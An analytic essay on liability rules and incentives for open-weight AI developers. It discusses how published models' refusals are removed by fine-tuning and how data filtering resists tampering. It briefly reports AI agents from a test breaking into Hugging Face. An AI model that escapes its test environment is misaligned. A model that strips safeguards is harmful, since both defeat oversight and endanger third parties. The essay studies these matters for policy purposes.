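*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how far an award can exceed a defendant's share of the loss. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and crashed, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

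McGee settled with the plaintiffs. At trial, they argued that Tesla's design and promotion of Autopilot had encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla owed only its own share of the losses, $42.6 million of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

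Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Leaving aside legal costs, refusing would have saved the company about $17 million if the jury had awarded only compensation. Because the jury also awarded punitive damages, refusing will instead cost Tesla about $183 million if the verdict stands.

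Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

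The Tesla verdict is weaker evidence than the bombing verdict of how juries would divide fault for a crime, because McGee was careless and did not mean to hurt anyone. A jury might assign more of the fault to a deliberate attacker and less to the company. But punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, and the company pays them alone. If a developer owed $30 million in compensation and a court allowed three times as much in punitive damages, it would pay $120 million in total, more than the $100 million loss.

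### What a developer can forecast

The table below shows what a developer would pay, in millions of dollars, for a $100 million loss caused by a misuser who has $1 million. It uses the careless party's share in four of these verdicts as the developer's share, excludes punitive damages, and assumes the threshold covers every kind of loss.

| Share of fault, and where a jury chose it | Several liability | Joint and several above 50% | Joint and several liability |
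|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Indianapolis motel) | 2 | 2 | 99 |
| 33% (Tesla) | 33 | 33 | 99 |
| 68% (World Trade Center) | 68 | 99 | 99 |
| 95% (CVS) | 95 | 99 | 99 |

Joint and several liability is the harshest of these rules for a developer but also the most predictable. Once the court holds the developer liable, the jury's percentages have little effect on what it pays, because nobody else can pay. Under several liability, the developer could owe $2 million or $95 million for the same harm, depending on those percentages.

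A threshold also makes a developer's average share a misleading guide to its average payment. Suppose a developer thinks that shares of 10%, 40% and 70% are equally likely. Its average share is 40%, and under several liability its average payment is $40 million. With a 50% threshold, the three payments are $10 million, $40 million and $99 million, which average almost $50 million.

These verdicts probably exaggerate the uncertainty, because extreme results attract appeals and publicity while ordinary cases settle. Judges also correct some extreme verdicts, as they did in the subway and motel cases. Still, a developer cannot look up the typical percentage of fault for releasing a model, since no jury has yet had to choose one. The developer also cannot choose which rule applies, because courts often apply the law of the place where the injury happened. Anyone can download published weights,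 so the victims may be in Indiana, New York or Germany.

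## How the developer's share changes its spending on misuse resistance

A developer that knows roughly what it would pay after a crime must also decide how much to spend on making the crime less likely. Economists usually treat this as a trade-off between the cost of precautions now and damages later. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) applies this approach to people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. The approach also suits a developer that shares liability for a loss with a misuser who has no money.

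### The spending decision

Let x be the amount the developer spends on misuse resistance, and p(x) the chance that someone uses the model to cause serious harm. More spending lowers this chance, though each extra dollar usually lowers it by less than the last. If the harm happens, the developer pays L. The developer does best by choosing the x that minimizes its expected cost, x + p(x)L.

The best level of precaution spending for society, x, minimizes x + p(x)H. This sum includes the whole harm, H, because someone suffers it whether or not a court awards damages. At the minimum, one more dollar of precautions would reduce the expected harm by one dollar. A developer whose liability, L, is well below H stops spending before that point.

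Suppose there is a 4% chance of a $100 million harm without precautions. Moderate precautions cost $0.3 million and lower the chance to 2.5%, while heavy ones cost $1.1 million and lower it to 1.5%. As before, the misuser has $1 million and bears 70% of the fault. The table assumes strict liability and gives total costs, including precautions, in millions of dollars.

| Precautions | Cost to society | Developer's cost if only the misuser is liable | Developer's cost under several liability | Developer's cost under joint and several liability |
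|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.96 |
| Moderate | 2.8 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 2.775 |
| Heavy | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.55 | 2.585 |

Heavy precautions are best for society. A developer that never pays damages has no financial reason to take precautions. Under several liability it chooses moderate precautions, because spending another $0.8 million would save it only $0.3 million in expected damages. Under joint and several liability the same spending would save it $0.99 million, so it chooses heavy precautions.

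With these figures, the developer starts taking moderate precautions once L exceeds $20 million and heavy ones once L exceeds $80 million. A large change in its share may therefore not change its spending. The 33% share in the Tesla verdict and the 68% share in the World Trade Center verdict would both lead to moderate precautions, while the Indianapolis motel's 2% would lead to none. If the developer could choose among more than three levels of precaution, its spending would respond more gradually to changes in its share.

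L also depends on the chance that the developer pays nothing, for instance because victims cannot prove which model the misuser ran. If victims win only one case in four, the expected payment after a harm falls to about $25 million under joint and several liability and $7.5 million under several liability. The developer then takes moderate precautions under joint and several liability but none under several liability. Difficulties of proof can affect spending as much as the rule for dividing the loss.

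### When a careful developer owes nothing

Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care pays no damages. Suppose everyone knows that courts require heavy precautions. The developer's total costs, in millions of dollars, are then:

| Precautions | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 3.96 |
| Moderate | 1.05 | 2.775 |
| Heavy | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Joint and several liability gives the developer a strong reason to meet the standard. Under several liability, the developer saves $50,000 by falling slightly short of the standard and paying 30% of any loss.

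That saving disappears once L exceeds $32 million, whereas under strict liability the developer took heavy precautions only if L exceeded $80 million. Shavell's explanation is that enough care removes liability altogether under negligence, while more care only makes a payment less likely under strict liability. A developer that expected Tesla's 33% share would narrowly prefer to meet the standard, at a cost of $1.1 million compared with $1.125 million for falling short.

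Juries may weaken this effect by assigning less fault to developers who were less careless. If a developer with moderate precautions could expect 20% of the fault instead of 30%, falling short would cost it only $0.8 million.

The need to prove causation could further weaken the developer's incentive to spend on precautions. The chance of harm is 2.5% with moderate precautions and 1.5% with heavy ones, so if harm occurs under moderate precautions, there is only a 40% chance that heavy ones would have prevented it. A court that required victims to show that the breach probably caused their loss would reject the claim if it had no better evidence. The developer could then spend $0.3 million on moderate precautions and expect to pay no damages, even under joint and several liability.

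Courts can avoid this result by relaxing the proof of causation, as the judges did in *Zuchowicz*. They can also use proportional liability, which multiplies the damages by the probability that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm. *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability* (Stremitzer and Tabbach, 2014) favours this rule where defendants may be insolvent and courts make mistakes. Here the developer would owe 40% of $99 million, or $39.6 million. Its total cost would be $1.29 million with moderate precautions, which is more than with heavy ones, so it would choose heavy precautions.

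### When other parties could also have prevented the harm

Much of the economic theory concerns several careless parties who could each have prevented the harm. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) finds that a negligence rule can lead all of them to take proper care, with or without a right of contribution (a right to recover part of the damages from the others). If everyone else is careful, a careless party pays for the whole loss, so it is better off being careful too. This result assumes that courts set the right standard and that everyone knows the relevant facts. A criminal misuser will not behave like a careful party, but a developer that must cover the whole loss still has the same reason to meet the standard.

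The reasoning fails under several liability. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) show this in *Joint Tortfeasors (Proofs)* with the example of two firms that dump waste at one landfill, where the damage from a leak grows faster than the amount dumped. Suppose the first firm dumps a reasonable amount and the second dumps too much. Under joint and several liability, the second firm pays for all the extra damage. Under several liability, it pays only a fraction, based on its share of the waste, and the victim cannot recover the rest because the first firm did nothing wrong. Dumping too much may therefore be profitable. A developer that shares the loss with a misuser who cannot pay has a similar incentive to spend too little on misuse resistance.

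Under strict liability, the two rules have the same effect in the landfill example if both firms can pay. Both lead to too much dumping, because each firm's extra waste also increases the other firm's bill. Kornhauser and Revesz concluded in an earlier article, *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989), that several of the rules courts use to divide damages are inefficient.

A downstream modifier that can pay damages also changes the developer's incentive. If the two companies are equally at fault, each bears $49.5 million under joint and several liability once contribution claims are settled. With that share, the developer takes only moderate precautions under strict liability but still takes heavy ones under negligence to meet the standard of care. If the modifier is anonymous, the developer faces the full $99 million and takes heavy precautions under either rule.

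### Developers that cannot pay

Developers can be judgment-proof too. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000, who treats liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. In his model, a defendant with very few assets takes no care under strict liability, and one with more assets takes more. Under negligence, a defendant begins to take full care before its assets could cover the whole harm.

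Ramakrishnan applies this to a hypothetical AI developer that has $5 billion and could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of the catastrophe. An advanced programme costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% chance. The comprehensive programme is best for society, because its expected total cost is $400 million, compared with about $2 billion for the basic one. But the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion. Under strict liability, its own expected total cost is $60 million with the basic programme, $75 million with the advanced one and $205 million with the comprehensive one, so it chooses the basic programme.

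A negligence standard that required the advanced programme would lead the developer to adopt it, because the developer would pay $50 million and owe no damages, while choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy has an expected cost of $60 million. On Ramakrishnan's figures, a standard that required the comprehensive programme would not be enough, because compliance would cost $200 million and the developer could save $140 million by choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy. He nevertheless thinks negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme.

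The advantage of negligence also depends on whether care takes effort or money. Shavell assumes it takes effort. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that if care costs money, a judgment-proof defendant takes more care under strict liability than under negligence. Misuse resistance costs mostly money, for salaries and computing, so it is uncertain which standard would lead a developer close to insolvency to take more care.

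Insurance can restore some of the incentive. An insurer that can check a developer's precautions can charge a lower premium for better ones, which rewards the developer before any harm occurs. If the insurer cannot check, the developer has less reason to be careful because the insurer will pay. A firm with few assets may not want insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would not have had to pay.

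When a developer has limited assets, joint and several liability can even give it less reason to prevent harm than several liability does. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, in which one party's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too. For example, a developer with $40 million might be able to limit how far an attack spreads, reducing the harm from $100 million to $60 million. Under several liability, its 30% share would fall from $30 million to $18 million. Under joint and several liability, it would owe $99 million if it didn't limit the attack and $59 million if it did. Either amount would bankrupt it, so it would gain nothing from limiting the attack. Joint and several liability may therefore have little effect on a small company, even if it makes a large one more careful.

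A developer already facing a ruinous claim may become less careful. Ramakrishnan warns that it might rush out risky new products, hoping to earn enough to survive, because it has little left to lose if they cause more harm.

### Making the developer pay what the misuser cannot

The strongest economic argument for making the developer pay the misuser's unpaid share comes from *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005). The paper considers a dangerous product, such as a gun, that competing manufacturers sell to people who may injure others. The manufacturer can make the product safer, and the buyer can use it more carefully.

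Under Proposition 1, it is best to hold only the buyer liable when buyers can pay for any harm they cause. Buyers then take proper care, and they will pay extra for safer products because these reduce the damages they expect to owe. Competition gives manufacturers a reason to supply such products.

Proposition 2 covers buyers who cannot pay in full. Among strict liability rules, the best is then residual liability, under which the manufacturer pays whatever the buyer cannot. Suppose the manufacturer spends x on the safety of each unit, harm of size H occurs with probability p, and the buyer has w. Competition brings the price of a unit to x + p(H − w), which covers the safety spending and the manufacturer's expected damages. The buyer also expects to pay pw in damages, for a total of x + pH, so the manufacturer and the buyer together bear the whole expected harm. The manufacturer chooses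 the right level of safety, and the price discourages people from buying too many dangerous products. Buyers still take too little care, because they can lose no more than w.

Hay and Spier say their analysis also covers deliberate crimes, because criminals can avoid causing unnecessary damage or look for lawful work. But several of their assumptions fail for open-weight models.

The most important factor is price, because a developer that gives its model away cannot pass its expected damages on to users. Liability still affects safety, because a developer that would owe $99 million compares that amount with the cost of precautions. Residual liability can therefore improve an open-weight model's safeguards without changing how many people use it, unless the developer decides not to release the model.

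In Hay and Spier's model, manufacturers pay for safety for each unit, whereas an AI developer pays once for precautions that apply to every copy, so expensive precautions are easier to justify if millions of people will download the AI model. Hay and Spier also assume that buyers can see how safe a product is and prefer a safer one if they might have to pay damages. But a misuser wants a less safe AI model and may try to remove its safeguards, so p(x) depends partly on how long those safeguards last.

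They also assume that manufacturers can pay, that victims receive compensation automatically, and that lawsuits cost nothing. They acknowledge that residual liability is practical only if the unpaid losses are large enough to justify the cost of litigation. Proposition 2 also assumes that all buyers are equally likely to cause harm. If some are much more dangerous than others, a higher price may drive away harmless buyers.

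Hay and Spier's model is also limited because it has only one manufacturer for each product. The Oklahoma City bomb combined fertilizer with diesel fuel in a rented truck, and they leave open whether the suppliers of all three should have paid. The same problem arises if a misuser combines one company's AI model with another's software and a third's rented computers.

Precautions can also make a model less useful to lawful users. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm, it might train the model to refuse far too often. If heavy precautions cost lawful users $0.5 million in lost usefulness, their total cost to society would rise to $3.1 million, and moderate precautions, at $2.8 million, would become the better choice. A developer that gives its weights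 away may ignore the users' loss and still choose heavy precautions under joint and several liability. Hay and Spier say they could extend their economic model to safety features that make a product less useful, but a market price would then reflect some of the lost value.

Hosted models fit a different analysis, *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025), which studies a platform that charges firms for access to its users. Some of the firms are harmful and cannot pay for the damage they do. If the platform must pay instead, it has a reason to raise its price, which drives harmful firms away if they value access less than safe firms do. If harmful firms value access more, the liable platform has a reason to spend more on detecting and blocking them.

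The best level of liability in this model can be lower than the unpaid loss, because the platform does not count all of the firms' benefits from using it and could screen them too strictly if it had to pay too much. Like the platform, a company that hosts an AI model can raise its price or suspend an account, but a developer can do neither once it has published the weights.

Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, also consider platforms that charge their users nothing and earn money elsewhere. They find that strict liability and negligence both lead such a platform to take efficient precautions. If the victims are outsiders, the two standards also lead to the same number of users. An open-weight developer is more like this platform than one that charges its users, although the platform earns more as more people join, while a developer may earn nothing from an extra download.

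### When nobody knows what reasonable care requires

The negligence figures above assume that developers know the standard in advance, but no court appears to have set one for publishing weights.

Uncertainty about how a court will rule can lead a developer to take too little care. If a court would find moderate precautions careless only 30% of the time, then under joint and several liability those precautions would cost the developer about $1.04 million on average, slightly less than the $1.1 million cost of heavy precautions.

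An unclear standard of care can cause a developer to overspend under joint and several liability and underspend under several liability. Suppose extreme precautions cost $1.8 million and lower the chance of harm to 1.2%, but are wasteful because they raise the total cost to society from $2.6 million to $3.0 million. If a court would find heavy precautions careless 60% of the time and extreme ones only 5% of the time, a developer facing joint and several liability would choose the extreme ones, at an expected cost of $1.86 million, compared with $1.99 million for heavy ones. With the same court, a developer facing several liability would do best with moderate precautions, at an expected cost of $1.05 million, even if the court was certain to find them careless.

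Ramakrishnan accepts that mistaken verdicts and legal costs could discourage developers from releasing useful capabilities even under negligence. He answers that judges can dismiss weak claims early, by ruling that the developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find it careless. Spier and Van Loo (2025) address a similar worry about online platforms in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, arguing that the risk of discouraging innovation should influence the choice between negligence and strict liability and the size of the damages, but does not justify a general immunity. Early dismissals would help careful developers most if judges had a clear idea of what care requires, which may take years of cases to develop.

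### The incentive not to investigate

To choose sensible precautions, a developer needs some idea of p(x), which it gets mainly by testing what its model could help a criminal do. Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages this testing because a victim could use the results as evidence, and proof that the developer knew of a danger could also lead to punitive damages. Makers of chemicals and other dangerous products have the same incentive not to test, but regulators often require them to test and report. He considers the problem especially serious for AI because society depends on developers to discover risks that nobody yet understands well, including help with biological weapons.

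Testing can also protect a developer by showing that it took care. Suppose a test costs $0.2 million and, without one, a developer cannot prove that it met the heavy standard. Testing and heavy precautions then cost a total of $1.3 million. Under joint and several liability, skipping the test and taking moderate precautions would cost $2.775 million, so the developer tests. Under several liability, skipping the test would cost only $1.05 million, so the developer skips it. Bearing a larger share of the loss can therefore encourage a developer to test, as long as courts treat a failure to test as careless.

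Punitive damages give a developer a strong reason to deal with a danger it has found, but also a reason not to test for one it suspects. If a developer tests its model, finds a serious danger and still takes only moderate precautions, a jury might add $90 million in punitive damages to its $30 million share. Its expected cost, including the test, would then be $3.5 million.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could still discourage developers from testing their models. Victims would not have to prove what the developer knew, but he says evidence of that knowledge would increase punitive damages and could lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. A developer would also lose the main legal benefit of testing, since proof of care would no longer be a defense. He adds that strict liability could make publishing weights more attractive than hosting, because harms are harder to trace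 to a published model. Negligence creates the same incentive, but it also lets a court find the developer careless for choosing a riskier kind of release without a good reason.

He suggests that legislatures could instead impose extra damages on developers that do not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose harm, or do not hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable for the failure to hire evaluators. In the $0.2 million test example, extra damages of just over $10 million for an untested model would make testing and heavy precautions the cheaper choice under several liability.

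Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties would be enough, particularly for harms large enough to bankrupt a developer. He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before any harm occurs, and to let independent experts or officials check that they do.

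## What misuse resistance can achieve once weights are public

The calculations so far assumed that heavy precautions cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 4% to 1.5%. For published weights, that reduction is realistic only if the precautions still work after someone alters the model. No safeguard can rule out misuse, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. According to *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026), the practical goal is to make a dangerous ability as expensive as possible to recover without destroying related useful skills.

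A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train in safeguards meant to survive later modification. It can also test how dangerous a hostile expert could make the model, release it in stages, or publish a less capable version. Testing and staged release don't change the model, so they help only if the developer acts on the results or others use the extra time.

### Safeguards added after training

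Developers usually train refusals into a model near the end of its development, and later changes to the model can remove them, as the uncensored versions of Llama 2 showed. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and was otherwise about as capable as the original (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that people can remove such safeguards within minutes. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*).

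A more ambitious approach is to remove the dangerous ability itself, so that the model can give little harmful help even without refusals. Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, tested whether existing methods can do this after training. In place of dangerous abilities, they used harmless ones such as geography, facts about film directors and programming in Perl, and the models had up to 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). A method had to remove the chosen ability, keep it from returning when the model was later altered, and leave related skills intact. None met all three conditions.

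In one experiment, models that refused all 159 geography questions still contained most of the answers. In another, researchers reduced a model's skill at Perl in five trials without measurably damaging its other skills, but very little retraining restored at least half of the lost skill each time. Broader changes often damaged the model's skill at Bash, another programming language, before they removed enough of its skill at Perl. A developer trying to remove hacking skills while keeping ordinary programming skills would probably have a similar problem.

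Proud and Fram conclude that removal after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". A developer that discovers a danger only when it tests the finished model therefore has no reliable way to repair it, and may have already spent most of its budget.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filtering the training data has produced better results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers removed documents related to dangerous biology, using a list of keywords and, in one version, a second program that checked some of the flagged documents. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

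The researchers then asked the models biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. They dropped questions that a model could answer by guesswork, since choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. On the harder of two remaining versions, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was not noticeably worse, and filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. However, the researchers chose to remove too much data rather than too little, so a virologist would probably find the filtered models less useful.

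O'Brien and colleagues tested durability by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, in as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted the retraining, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. This is the best published result for a model of that size, but each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. OpenAI assumed in its own tests that an attacker could spend at least $1 million on computing.

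Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such information could also read it without a model's help. That is reassuring for simple facts, but less so for a long technical procedure that a novice would need explained.

Researchers have since disagreed about how much protection filtering gives. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and concluded that filtering may give them little or no lasting resistance to tampering.

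*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than filtering by actively suppressing medical knowledge in a 1-billion-parameter model throughout the main stage of training. Retraining the model to match an unfiltered one then took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also removed more of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep, although this trade-off improved as models became larger. The trend is encouraging, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 2,800 times as many as the model in this experiment and about 400 times as many as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

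Partial filtering may achieve little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that reduction. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it had filtered its data, even if the model it released had nearly the same abilities as an unfiltered one.

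### Testing for the worst case

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most detailed public example of a developer attacking its own model before releasing it. The researchers removed the model's refusals and used OpenAI's own training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a large computing budget but could not train such a model from scratch.

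In biology, the altered model improved substantially but scored below o3, OpenAI's hosted model, on all of the company's internal tests except one, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high capability. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and neither version could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the altered model did not reach high capability in either field.

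In the second part of the study, the researchers tested how much gpt-oss would add to what other open-weight models already offered. On most biology tests, another open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. If anything, the comparison overstated what gpt-oss would add, because the researchers did not give its competitors the same extra training.

Adding little to existing risk is a reasonable argument for a single release, but the argument weakens when every developer relies on it. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even though no single release looks like a large step. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend judging the absolute risk as well.

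Worst-case testing is valuable because it shows the developer what others could turn the published model into, which testing the model's refusals cannot show.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's October 2026 release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a developer can achieve by removing material from the later stages of training. Moonshot found that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although hacking was not the aim. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this improvement to security-related text in its general data and to security tasks in the practice problems it used later. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

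The cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills lowered its score from 90.5% to 81% on a test that used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and allowed three attempts at each task. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of what would have been a 57.2 percentage point gain.

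K3 was already of some use to attackers. In tests by British and American government institutes, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The US standards agency NIST, which reported the results, said K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

The cuts seem to have reduced the model's ordinary usefulness only a little. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a demanding programming test, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. That programming skill also helps to explain why the cuts had a limited effect, because finding a flaw in a program draws on many of the skills needed to write one. Biology may be easier to filter, because a model can be excellent at programming or history without knowing much about viruses. The 9.5-point difference applies to the model as Moonshot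 released it, and someone who retrained it on security material might recover some of the lost ability.

Moonshot defends the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro remains behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months, so publishing it does not extend what AI can do for hackers. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Maier considers the argument serious but notes that nobody outside the company can check the comparison with hosted models.

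The argument also leaves out the control that a company keeps over a hosted model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute has estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best hosted ones, but warns that the open-weight models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

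Unlike the other precautions, a delay cannot be undone by altering the model later. If software companies spend the extra months using a hosted model to find and fix flaws in their software, those flaws will be gone when the weights are released. The benefit depends on how quickly the companies work, and a delay of a week or two gives them little time.

### The example with weak safeguards

Suppose the precautions cost the same as before but misusers can usually get around them. Moderate precautions then lower the chance of harm from 4% to only 3.9%, and heavy ones to 3.8%. The table assumes strict liability and gives total costs in millions of dollars.

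| Precautions | Cost to society | Developer's cost under several liability | Developer's cost under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 1.2 | 3.96 |
| Moderate | 4.2 | 1.47 | 4.161 |
| Heavy | 4.9 | 2.24 | 4.862 |

The developer now buys no precautions under either rule, and society is better off if it buys none. Even a developer that expects to pay $99 million after a crime has no reason to spend $300,000 on moderate precautions, because they reduce its expected damages by only $99,000. With the durable safeguards assumed earlier, the same spending reduced expected damages by $1.485 million. The developer can still avoid the $3.96 million in expected damages by not publishing the weights, so liability affects only its decision whether to publish.

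Between these extremes, the rule for dividing the loss can change what the developer does. Under joint and several liability, moderate precautions are worth their cost to the developer if they reduce the chance of harm to below about 3.7%. Under several liability, where the developer pays $30 million, they have to reduce it to below 3%. If the precautions would leave a 3.4% chance of harm, for example, the developer would take them only under joint and several liability.

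Moonshot's figures allow a rough estimate of how effective a real precaution might be. If the chance of harm fell in proportion to the hacking score, removing the material would lower it from 4% to about 3.6%. That reduction would be worth about $416,000 to a developer facing joint and several liability and $126,000 to one facing several liability. Assuming proportionality probably overstates the benefit, since an attacker who can choose among many targets needs to succeed only once.

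Weak safeguards can be worthwhile if the possible harm is very large. Moderate precautions that lower the chance of harm by only 0.1 percentage points save the developer more than they cost once its liability exceeds $300 million. This gives a wealthy developer a reason to filter out material on biological weapons even if the filter is far from perfect.

Liability can encourage data filtering, the most promising safeguard, only if it influences the developer before training, perhaps a year before any release. If filtering uses 1% of the computing, it costs $1 million for a model that costs $100 million to train. A court decision that arrives after training can still make the developer reconsider publication, but filtering the data at that point would mean repeating much of the training.

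### Reasonable care when no safeguard lasts

Safeguards that do not last also weaken a victim's negligence claim. The owner of the World Trade Center could at least point to an additive that might have made fertilizer harder to detonate. In the example with weak safeguards, a developer can answer that moderate precautions would have cost $300,000 and prevented only $100,000 of expected harm, so omitting them was not careless.

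Causation would be even harder to prove. If harm occurs when the developer has taken no precautions, there is only a 5% chance that heavy precautions would have prevented it. Proportional liability would not help much either, because the developer would owe only 5% of $99 million, or $4.95 million, and a 4% chance of paying that amounts to an expected cost of less than $200,000.

A court could also make the opposite mistake by treating a standard set of safeguards as compulsory whether or not they last. Under joint and several liability, a developer would then spend $1.1 million on heavy precautions to avoid $3.96 million in expected damages, although the precautions would prevent only $200,000 of expected harm. To avoid this mistake, a court would have to examine how the model performs after a hostile expert has altered it, and give little credit for refusals that the expert can remove.

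In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) argues that developers cannot feasibly prevent people from modifying published weights, and that broad duties of reasonable care therefore favour closed models. He is right that a duty to prevent all modification would amount to a ban on publication, but a court could limit the duty to what a developer does before release. If no safeguard lasts, reasonable care would mainly mean worst-case testing and a defensible decision about whether, when and in what form to release the weights.

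Industry practice offers courts little guidance on that decision. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for additional safety tests, but DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. In their earlier report, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when to publish weights, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A victim could cite OpenAI's testing to show that such care is feasible, and a developer that skipped it could reply that most of its competitors did too. Courts do not have to accept an industry's habits as reasonable, but a judge who rejected them would need another basis for deciding how much risk justifies withholding a model that many people would use lawfully.

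## From expected liability to the decision to publish, delay or withhold

A developer that expects to lose more in court than it gains from publishing has a reason to keep its weights private, even if publishing them would do the public far more good than harm. The developer's decision therefore depends as much on its own gain from publishing as on how a court would divide the loss.

### The release condition

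Let G be the developer's gain from publishing, before it pays for precautions or damages. As before, x is its spending on misuse resistance, p(x) is the chance of serious harm, and L is what it pays if the harm happens. Publishing is worth G − x − p(x)L to the developer. It publishes if this is above zero and no other option, such as selling hosted access, is worth more. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes a private laboratory in nearly the same way, as maximizing its profit minus the share of the harm it bears.

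Publishing is worth B − x − p(x)H to society, where H is the whole harm and B is everyone's gain, including the developer's. The developer's decision can be wrong for society even when L equals H, because G may be very different from B.

Most of the gain from publishing an open-weight model usually goes to people who pay the developer nothing. In July 2026, after AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' recorded actions. The commercial models they tried first refused to process real attack code. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, they finished the job with GLM 5.2, a free open-weight model from Z.ai that they ran on their own machines. Users who do pay for access may pay a company other than the developer. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*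 (2026) points out that any company with servers can sell access to a published model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

Liability, by contrast, grows with the number of copies. If twice as many people download a model, the chance that one of them causes serious harm might rise from 1.5% to 3%. Under joint and several liability, the developer's expected damages would rise from about $1.5 million to $3 million. A company selling access would also have about twice the revenue, but a developer that gives its weights away may earn little more than before. If a model became popular enough, the expected damages could exceed the developer's benefit from publishing it, and the developer would learn this only after it could no longer recall the weights.

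G can also overstate the benefit to society, because some of a developer's gain may come from making a competitor's product less valuable, which is a loss to the competitor. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* warns that developers may therefore publish too much when the harm from misuse falls on strangers. It also warns that a company that earns subscription revenue from a hosted model may keep the weights private even when publishing them would help other people defend themselves.

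### What each rule does to the decision

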